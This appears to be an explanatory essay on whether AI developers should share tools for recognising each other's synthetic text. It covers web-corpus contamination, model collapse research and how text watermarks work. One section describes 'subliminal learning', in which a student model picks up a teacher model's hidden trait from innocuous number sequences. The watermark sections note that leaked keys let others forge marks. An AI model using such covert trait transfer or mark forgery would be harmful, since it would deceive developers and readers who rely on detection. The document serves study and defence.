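# Whether AI developers should share tools to recognize each other's synthetic text

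## What would developers share, and what would they use it for?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on enormous collections of text, called training corpora, which come mostly from the public web. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have written a growing share of the text on the web. The corpora used to train new models therefore include synthetic text, meaning text written entirely or mostly by a language model.

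A developer that wants to measure or remove synthetic text must first recognize it. Several developers now watermark their models' output with a statistical pattern that readers cannot see, but each can detect only its own watermark. They could share tools to recognize one another's text, although they are competitors and some of those tools are secret.

### How a corpus comes to contain other developers' text

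A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and a random draw picks one of the likely ones. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely continuations and "sugary" is not, so a random number decides between the first two. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer adjusts the model until its predictions fit the training text. Phrasing that is common in that text tends to become common in the model's output.

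Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. An average crawl holds 2.74 billion page captures, of which 1.59 billion contain at least 500 characters of real text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Developers then filter these pages. *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus drawn from twelve years of crawls, started with 184.9 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, and removing spam and adult sites left 39.1 billion, before the finer selection for quality. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes similar filtering for a commercial model. Its developers dropped malicious addresses, kept English and Chinese pages, removed repetitive text and near-duplicates, and used two specially trained language models to select high-quality pages. They trained on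 20.7 trillion tokens. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) started from a smaller mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources.

Filters of this kind are a poor way to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a page. Some website owners run programs that trap crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports finding one such page in FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl. The page included the words "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters, only 3.0% of the archived maze pages got through. But those pages were gibberish from a simple program that strings words together by how often one follows another. Fluent prose from a current language model has far fewer flaws for a quality filter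 to detect.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022, and that the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Their estimate for English pages is 33%. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a 2026 Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages collected in July 2026, though on more than a third of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Both teams used the same free classifier, which judges text by its style. Pew reported the share of pages that the classifier flagged, while Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages, weighted their sample to match the whole crawl and corrected for the classifier's mistakes. The threefold gap between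 these two careful estimates for English pages, made a month apart with the same tool, suggests how hard it is to recognize synthetic text from style alone.

No developer's model produces all of this text, so every developer's corpus includes output from its rivals' models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. They still found pages with a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and they accept that their model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

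### What one developer can see

Watermarks are one apparent solution. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated content, and Anthropic and several other large developers are adding watermarks to their models' text in response. The watermark replaces the arbitrary random number in the draw described above. Instead, a secret number called the key and the last few words determine which of the likely tokens the model picks. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices fit it.

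Nobody can read a watermark without its key, and each developer has its own key. Anthropic explains that its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, and that "it can't tell whether the text was written by a different AI". This is true even if the other model's text is also watermarked. Claude's watermarking method is a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024, so two developers can use nearly the same technique and still be unable to read each other's watermarks.

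Anthropic can sort the web pages in a corpus into those that probably contain Claude's writing and all the others, but the second group mixes a novelist's blog with the output of ChatGPT and Gemini. Srinivasan (2024) pointed out in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, that anyone trying to check a text properly must try every developer's detector, and that if none finds a match, they still cannot know whether they missed the right one.

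### What developers could share

Developers could help one another in at least six ways. The list runs roughly from the least revealing to the most.

1. A public labelling standard is a common format for declaring where a file came from. The C2PA standard works this way: software attaches a cryptographically signed note to the file, and any compatible program can read it. The standard gives away nothing about a model, but it also does little for prose. The free tool on Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads these notes in files and does not check text.

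2. Answers from a detector come next. The developer keeps the detector on its own machines, other people send in texts, and each gets back a verdict. As of December 2026 Anthropic offers this as a private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists those who may apply, among them regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organizations, as well as some businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output. Rival developers are not on the list.

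3. Detector software would let the recipient run the test at home, on as many texts as it likes and without showing them to anyone. The recipient could also take the software apart. Srinivasan thought it unsettled whether a developer can publish a watermark detector without making the mark easy to remove or forge.

4. A classifier needs no watermark and no key. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, has released one that anyone can download, and it is the one that both Visokay and Pew's researchers used.

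5. Logs of outputs are a record of everything a model has written. Someone holding a suspicious text could search the record for a passage with the same meaning, even if the wording had changed. The developer would have to store all its output indefinitely, and that output includes what users asked for in private.

6. The keys themselves would let a rival test any text, at any volume, for good. They would also let the rival put the mark on text that the developer's model never wrote. A developer can change its key for future output, but whoever holds the old one can go on reading, and imitating, everything marked with it.

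The classifier's place on the list is debatable. Pangram's classifier reveals no developer's secrets, because Pangram holds no developer's key. But a developer might train a classifier on its own private outputs, perhaps including those of unreleased models, and a rival could study that classifier for clues to how those models write.

### Checking one text and scanning a corpus

Which of these tools is worth having depends on the task. A teacher, an editor or an ordinary reader may want to know whether one text is synthetic, while a developer preparing to train a model wants to check billions of documents. Public discussion tends to treat the two tasks as one, although they require very different things from a detector.

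A detector's detection rate is the share of synthetic texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. If a detector checks 1,000 pages, 200 of them synthetic, and flags 180 of the synthetic pages and 8 of the 800 human ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. About one in 24 of its flags is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 pages were synthetic, the same rates would produce flags on about 9 synthetic pages and 10 human ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

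A wrong flag on a single text can harm the person who wrote it. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing was awarded, the organizers placed the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organizers had not reached a conclusion when the researchers wrote. Srinivasan argued that even a 1% false positive rate is probably too high for uses such as education. A clean result isn't very reassuring either. Anthropic warns that text without a detectable mark may still be Claude's, for instance because the passage is very short or someone has heavily edited it.

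A developer scanning a corpus can tolerate far more error. If a quarter of a crawl's 1.59 billion usable pages are synthetic, a 1% false positive rate means discarding about 12 million human pages, a bearable loss for a developer who already removes pages in bulk for poor quality. Missed detections also matter less, because a detector that finds only half of the synthetic pages still halves their number.

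A detector's false positives do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of writing. Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's free classifier to a 1% false positive rate on test collections of human writing, then ran it on web crawls from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of pages in English only and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A developer that used it as a filter would have lost more than a quarter of the human writing on bilingual pages and could not have seen this from the overall flag rate.

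The two jobs differ even more in volume. In the same study, the free classifier processed about 30 texts a second. At that speed, one copy would need about 20 months for a single crawl and 41 years for the 39.1 billion documents of *CuraWeb*. A big developer that had the software could run a thousand copies and finish the larger job in about two weeks. Paying for each answer would be much harder. The researchers ran the free classifier on all 5.1 million pages of their sample, but Pangram charges by the word for its commercial detector, so they could afford to run it on only 20,100 of those pages, each cut to 750 words.

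Privacy matters in both jobs, though for different people. Someone checking a single text may be sending a student's essay or an unpublished manuscript to a company that could keep it, and Srinivasan suggested forbidding detection services to store or sell what people submit. The pages in a web corpus are mostly public already, but a developer would want to hide which ones it selected. If it sent every document to a rival's detector, the rival would learn what it had collected and considered worth training on.

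Answers from a detector suit a reader checking one text, but a developer with a corpus needs detector software, a classifier or the keys so that it can run the detection itself. The access Anthropic has opened so far provides only answers, which would do little for a rival cleaning a corpus even if Anthropic let rivals use it.

### Each developer holds what the others need

Before most text watermarks existed, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that nobody knew how to track synthetic text at scale. They suggested one option was for everyone who builds or deploys language models to share the information needed to determine where a text came from.

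Anthropic can find Claude's text without help, but Google and OpenAI hold the tools for recognizing their own models' watermarked text, and they lack Anthropic's. A developer that opens its detector to rivals learns nothing new about its own corpus unless they open theirs. Ten developers making these arrangements in pairs would have to grant access 90 times. Srinivasan proposed a trusted organization that would keep a register of detectors and perhaps run them, modeled on the body that coordinates internet domain names. The terms of access would matter as much as the system for providing it. If the tools were open to all, a developer could keep its own closed and still recognize everyone else's text, whereas a reciprocal arrangement would require it to share its detector before using the others.

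## What does unrecognized synthetic text do to a model trained on it?

A developer gains from recognizing its rivals' text only if that text makes its models worse. The best-known fear is model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues' term for a decline in quality when each new model is trained on the output of earlier ones. In early collapse, models lose the rare parts of the original text, such as unusual words and little-known facts. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original text and often has almost no variety.

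### How repeated copying removes variety

A very simple language model might learn only how often each word occurs in its training text, then write new text by drawing words at random in those proportions. If "quince" appears once in a 1,000-word corpus, a new text of the same length will contain it once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it won't contain it. A model trained on a text without "quince" gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Common words last longer, but their counts also drift at random, and after enough rounds only one word remains.

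Numbers lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose someone measures the heights of ten people, calculates the average and the variance (a measure of spread), draws ten new heights from a bell curve with that average and variance, and repeats the process with the new heights. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but the errors multiply from round to round instead of canceling. For example, a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the original. With ten heights in each round, a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 7 centimeters typically shrinks to about 4 millimeters after 50 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero for any fixed sample size, while the average drifts away from the true one.

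Larger samples make this much slower. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates that with n samples in each round, the standard deviation falls to about zero after roughly n rounds. A word survives for a number of rounds roughly proportional to its count in the original corpus. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar calculation to the public web, which holds roughly a quadrillion tokens, and concludes that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare words and facts would disappear much sooner.

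Real language models can also have errors that these examples leave out. A model may be too simple to represent the original text, or its training may settle on a poor approximation, and the next model then learns those errors too.

### A small model trained on its own output

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further) on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 tokens of its own. The continuations formed a synthetic corpus as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model, and so on for nine generations.

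The paper measures performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 34 means roughly that the model is as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original text, performance worsened by what the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The damage was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

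The experiment shows that collapse can happen, but its conditions were unusually harsh. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared beam search with the random draws that chatbots normally use, running a similar nine-generation loop on two small models. The perplexity of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, rose from 29 to 78 with beam search and to between 45 and 59 with various kinds of random draw. The contrast was greater for the newer SmolLM2, whose perplexity rose from 13 to 89 with beam search but only from 13.4 to 14.8 with plain random draws.

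### Adding to the old text instead of replacing it

The other harsh condition was that each generation's text replaced most or all of what came before. On the web, new pages join the old ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for the next one to train on. When the new collection replaced the old one, prediction errors on the original kind of story grew with every generation, and by the eighth a model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added each new collection to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell.

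A growing corpus might help because it is bigger, so the researchers also tested purely synthetic corpora that grew at the same pace. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. Much of the benefit therefore came from the original text.

The team also proved a version of the result for a simple linear model. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, round i adds an error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded no matter how many rounds follow.

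A model can lose details even when its error stays bounded. In a companion test on pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the broad differences between people, but the models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Drayson and colleagues found that mixing in text from earlier generations made little difference when they kept the size of the training set fixed. Real developers fall somewhere between these two setups, since they add to their stock of text over the years but train on only a selection.

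### How much harm a small share can do

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They argued that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, in the sense that adding more training data eventually stops helping. Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model learns to predict one number from several others. In its simplest form, the error on real data is approximately

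σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities the model must estimate, and σ² is the random noise in the data. The synthetic share is p, and c² measures how far the synthetic examples differ from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below p²c².

How much that floor matters depends on its height. If d = 100 and σ² and c² are both 1, the floor with 1% synthetic data is 0.0001, and the first term falls to that level only at a million examples. With 25% synthetic data the floor is 0.0625, and the first term falls to that level at 1,600 examples. The 1% claim is correct in this setting, but the harm at that share is tiny unless the synthetic data is very bad.

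The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a filter would help. Suppose that 24% of a corpus is synthetic, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for crawled web pages. A filter that removes half of the synthetic text and no human text would reduce that share to about 14% and lower the floor by two thirds. One that removes 90% would reduce it to about 3% and lower the floor by 98%. Even a mediocre detector would therefore be useful, if the text it misses is no worse than the text it catches.

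The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from linear regression. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on children's stories mixed with good synthetic imitations. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came from more training, and the researchers predicted that the improvement would eventually stop. They also tried giving the synthetic data less weight, but in the linear model the best weight approached zero as the data grew, which amounts to discarding the synthetic data. A scheme that mixed real and synthetic data over several rounds restored normal improvement, but it required knowing which data was synthetic and still did worse than using the real portion alone.

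### What counts as collapse

Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Others look for the loss of rare data, or for invented data that the original would never have contained. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

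Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which results apply to large developers, who have growing corpora, improving filters and a great deal of text from before chatbots. They expect models to lose rare material, though they cannot say how much or how fast, but they do not expect a catastrophic rise in error. They warn that minority groups may suffer most of the harm. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the team is partly assessing its own side of the dispute. Still, its forecast fits the evidence from both sides better than predictions that models will become useless or that nothing will happen.

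Average error is a poor measure of lost variety. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that a developer trains a large model once, so an average over many hypothetical training runs does little to predict the result of that one run.

Theoretical work in 2026 has moved toward groups of models that learn from one another, which is closer to the case of rival developers. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as points in a network, with links showing which models learn from which. A model collapses if a chain of links leads to it from a model with no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on a rival's output can avoid collapse if the rival learns only from stable sources. By this account, a developer depends on its rivals to keep enough human text in their training data.

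*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed amounts of human text do not seem to be enough, and that how much is enough remains an open question. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little earlier work on the long-term effects of training on other developers' models' output, even though this happens on the web. Most of the evidence comes from models that learned from their own earlier versions. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that rivals' models might make different mistakes and so preserve more variety between them. But there is less variety to preserve if they all favor the same common phrases and facts.

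### How much new web text is synthetic

The harm depends on how much of the training text is synthetic, and that share varies widely across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 synthetic or AI-edited text appeared on 29.5% of pages on .com sites and about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites. They also grouped sites by how many important sites link to them. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least-connected groups accounted for nearly four fifths of the increase since 2021.

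A developer could therefore reduce the share of synthetic text in its training data without a detector by favoring well-connected and institutional sites, but this would narrow the corpus. Small sites probably hold much of the unusual human writing that a model is most likely to lose in early collapse, so avoiding them could cause the collapse that the developer wanted to prevent.

These figures all cover entire crawls, including old pages. The Pew study's figure of more than a third for pages dated after ChatGPT's release suggests that newly written text has a higher synthetic share. Visokay and colleagues also review other measurements of new text. A study of newly archived English pages by Dolezal and colleagues found a large increase between 2022 and mid-2025. The company Graphite found that the share among new English articles rose sharply, then stayed about level from early 2025 to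 early 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share in the whole crawl rose faster than before. Both trends can be real, because the whole crawl's share keeps rising as new pages join or replace old ones, and because articles are only one kind of page. An audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 found signs of AI use in about 9%.

Visokay and colleagues have the strongest method of these. Besides correcting for false positives, they checked English pages with a second detector that works differently, and they used collections of known synthetic text to estimate how much each detector misses. If people now use models or prompts whose text is harder to recognize than the text in those collections, the true share is higher than the estimate. The study also counts a page as synthetic if a language model only edited it, so 24% of pages does not mean 24% of tokens. Some of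 those edited pages, such as a person's own essay with corrected grammar, may not harm a model trained on them.

None of these studies measured the corpora that developers use. Quality filters might lower the share of synthetic text by removing spam, or raise it by keeping more of the smooth prose that machines write.

### Filtering before training

*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that research on collapse has described the problem but not what a developer should do with an unlabeled corpus. In one of the few experiments that start with such a corpus, Drayson and colleagues trained a classifier on human text and the output of 27 language models, then used it to choose training text for GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Half of the available text was human and half came from the models being trained.

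Rather than delete the text the classifier flagged, the researchers drew a new training set at random, with a higher chance of drawing texts that looked more human. They could draw the same text up to ten times. Over nine generations, models trained on all the text got steadily worse, while models trained on the resampled text did not. At the end, perplexity was between 1.5% and 26% lower with resampling, depending on the model and how it generated text. The classifier was only about 86% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

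The reweighted models also did better than models trained on the human half alone, which is what a perfect detector would have left. The researchers take this as evidence that some synthetic text is useful. Another possible reason is that the reweighted models had more training than the human-only ones, since their training set, counting repeats, was 1.5 times the size of the whole pool. The models had only 117 million and 360 million parameters, and the team fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch. The experiment makes a good case that imperfect detection can help, but it doesn't show how much a large developer would gain.

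Ordinary quality filters let some machine-made nonsense through, so *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from. Checking billions of pages for correctness is expensive, but shared tools would make it easier to recognize their origin.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model trained on a rival's text can pick up the rival's habits as well as its errors. The most visible example is a model that misidentifies itself, as users noticed in December 2024 when DeepSeek's V3 sometimes said it was ChatGPT. DeepSeek later found answers from OpenAI's models in web pages in its training data, which could explain the mistake, though deliberate training on ChatGPT's output could have had the same result. A developer can correct a mistaken name with a little fine-tuning, but a habit that nobody has noticed, such as a rival's characteristic factual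 error or its tendency to flatter, is harder to correct.

Models can also pick up traits that are not present in the words of the training text. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in some smaller open-weight models. No content filter could catch it, because the text contains nothing suspicious.

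Subliminal learning is a weak reason to identify rivals' text. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student had different base models, the models from which fine-tuning starts. A plausible reason is that training on the numbers moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, rather than teaching the student anything general about cats. This would reproduce the trait only if both models started with nearly the same parameters. Competing developers usually train their own base models, so a rival's text should not transmit hidden traits in this way.

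The danger is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model. The developer can recognize that text with its own watermark, and usually knows where it came from. But the same danger can arise between companies that build on the same open-weight model. The 2026 paper's title suggests that the effect may depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters. If so, the risk from a web corpus is even lower.

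### Synthetic text that developers choose

The strongest objection to filtering is that developers already train on synthetic text on purpose, and their models get better. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Meta trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same quality 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks gave worse results in many subjects. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which also designs synthetic text for training, reports training up to 7.7 times faster than with open web data.

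These results show that synthetic text is not harmful simply because a machine wrote it, but they do not show that the synthetic text on the web is harmless. Developers who rephrase pages choose good originals, keep the facts and decide how much to include. A website owner who publishes hundreds of machine-written product reviews does none of this. In the formula above, a developer can keep c² small in text it commissions but cannot control c² in text it happens to collect. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly distinguishes careless additions, which may cause collapse, from careful selection, which can reduce the harm or even turn it into a benefit.

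A more radical objection is that powerful models may not need filters at all. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, with and without the usual filters. Filtered text was better for small models and short training runs. With enough computing power, unfiltered text produced better models than any of the five filters they tried, including one that kept only 2.1% of the text. They also mixed in documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. Small models did worse with these documents added, but larger ones eventually did better with most of the mixtures than without the shuffled text.

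Mohri and colleagues estimate that using the whole crawl without a filter would become worthwhile only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times more than the largest training run they cite. Their text also dates from before 2023, when the web held little synthetic text, and they say it is unclear whether more of it would do harm. A large model can easily tell shuffled words from normal writing, but they do expect harm from false content that looks just like good content. A fluent synthetic page with a mistake in it fits that description well.

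Quality therefore matters more than origin, but origin is still useful to know. A developer that can recognize synthetic pages can check them more strictly, keep the good ones and control the total amount. In Meta's experiments, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. If a developer mixes one third rephrased text with two thirds web text, and a quarter of that web text is already synthetic, half of its training corpus is synthetic when it intended only a third.

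## How does a text watermark work, and what does a rival need to read it?

A developer that wants to control the amount of synthetic text in its corpus could test each page for rivals' watermarks. The main watermarking methods all act when a language model picks its next token. They tie that choice to numbers that look random but that anyone with the key can recalculate.

### Replacing the random number

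Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, described the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. He proposed replacing the random number that determines each choice of token with the output of a pseudorandom function, a formula that computes a number from the key and the last few tokens. The same inputs always give the same number, but nobody without the key can predict it.

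Suppose a model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" a probability of 40%. The function assigns each word a number r between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.4 for "grey", the values are about 0.31 and 0.10, so the model picks "overcast". After a different run of words, r might be 0.3 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", giving about 0.13 and 0.41, and the model would pick "grey". Across many such contexts, the model still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, so readers don't notice a difference.

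Someone with the key can recalculate r for every word in a text. In human writing these numbers average one half, because the writer chose the words without knowing their numbers. In watermarked text the average is higher, because the watermark tends to select words with high numbers. If every choice were between two equally likely words, the average would be two thirds. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

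In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson calls this method the Gumbel Softmax Scheme and notes that it needs a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the key can't affect the choice.

### Counting green tokens

Two months after that lecture, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced a method that changes the probabilities themselves. Before each new token, a formula uses the previous token to split the model's vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the strictest version, the model may use only green tokens. This gives a strong signal but sometimes produces bad text, because "Obama" might be on the red list right after the model writes "Barack".

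The practical version gives green tokens a bonus instead. In the researchers' main example, the bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. If a red token has a probability of 99% and its only competitor is green, the model still picks the red one 93% of the time. The bonus therefore has most of its effect when tokens are about equally likely, which is when the choice between them matters least.

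To test a text, a detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. A person who doesn't know the lists should use about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z measures how many standard deviations G is above the count expected by chance.

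Suppose γ is 0.5 and 60% of a text's tokens are green. In a 200-token text, 120 tokens are green, where chance would give about 100. The standard deviation is 7.1, so z is about 2.8, a score that roughly one human text in 430 would reach. In a 1,000-token text, 600 tokens are green, where chance would give about 500. The standard deviation is 15.8, so z is about 6.3, which would happen by chance in about one text in 8 billion.

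A watermark is easier to detect in longer text because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while chance variation grows only with its square root. A weak watermark therefore needs much more text. If 60% of tokens are green, z reaches 4 after 400 tokens, but at 55% it takes 1,600.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000. They had Meta's OPT-1.3B continue news-like web pages, and the test detected 98.4% of the 200-token continuations. The continuations averaged about 160 green tokens, a much stronger signal than in the example above. Most of the misses came from predictable text, including passages the model had memorized from human writing.

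A developer can calculate a watermark's false positive rate in advance, whereas it has to estimate a classifier's from samples of human writing that may not resemble the web. A threshold of 4 would wrongly flag fewer than 50,000 of the 1.59 billion usable pages in an average crawl. A developer scanning a corpus might prefer a threshold of 2.33, which has a false positive rate of 1%. A text with 60% green tokens would need only 136 tokens to reach that threshold.

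The calculation assumes that each token is an independent coin toss. A page that repeats a product name fifty times repeats the same toss fifty times, so it could reach the threshold by luck. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once, which matters because the web is full of menus, slogans and copied notices.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text returns to Aaronson's principle of changing the source of randomness and leaving the probabilities alone. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token through a knockout tournament:

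1. A formula combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a number that fixes all the scores for this step.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The model draws a set of candidates according to its usual probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and a random draw settles ties.
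5. The winners meet in the next round, with new scores, until one token is left. The model writes that token.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the seed gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Overcast" wins a match unless both contestants are "grey", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. After other words the seed is just as likely to favor "grey", so each word keeps its original probability on average across contexts.

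The researchers generally used 30 rounds. Running these rounds one by one would require drawing about a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them. Each round leaves less choice for the next, so later rounds add less to the signal.

A detector averages the scores of the tokens that appear in a text, over every round. For human text the average should be close to one half. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, gives the test as

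z = (g − ½) / √(1/(4mT))

where g is the average score, m is the number of rounds and T is again the number of tokens. With 30 rounds, an average of 0.52 gives a z of about 3.1 for 200 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. The surplus is tiny, but the detector has 30 scores per token to average, so it can distinguish it from chance.

Google tested how watermarking affects quality by sending a random share of Gemini users' requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower, differences small enough to be due to chance. People who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no significant preference. On a smaller Google model, the watermark added 0.57% to the time needed to generate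 each token.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, and Google ran the live test itself and published only totals. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On prose, the watermark changed the text no more than changing the random seed did. On programming problems, it made no measurable difference to Gemma but lowered Llama's share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points.

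A watermark with a fixed key can still make a model's answers to the same question more alike, even when each answer looks normal. Dathathri and colleagues accept some loss of variety between answers in their standard version. That version also turns off the watermark for a token if the four tokens before it have already served as context in the response, because repeating the same bias can get a model stuck in a loop. Developers can choose a stronger setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

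### Where the signal runs out

Every method of this kind needs places where any of several tokens would be acceptable. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka gives a three-sentence description of a cold day with seven interchangeable pairs, such as "light" or "gentle" breeze and "cup" or "mug" of tea. These pairs allow 128 versions, so if a key picked one word from each pair, a person would match all seven picks by accident once in 128 tries. A full match is therefore weak evidence, and even a better detector could not get much more from three sentences.

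Factual writing offers fewer such choices. In Anthropic's example, a sentence says that Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*, and only "Mathematica" is right as the next word. Code has the same problem because one wrong token can break a program, although the comments programmers write for one another leave more freedom.

Proofreading leaves an even weaker watermark. Suppose Claude corrects a 1,000-token essay, freely choosing 50 of the tokens and copying the rest. In the green-list example, the 950 copied tokens would contain about 475 green ones and Claude's 50 would contain 30. The total would be 505, compared with 500 expected by chance, so z would be about 0.3. If Claude had written the whole essay, z would be 6.3. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

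At a 1% false positive rate, Nemecek and colleagues detected the watermark in only 39% of 200-token prose passages from either model, and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. Watermarked code was barely distinguishable from unwatermarked code at any length. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell them apart.

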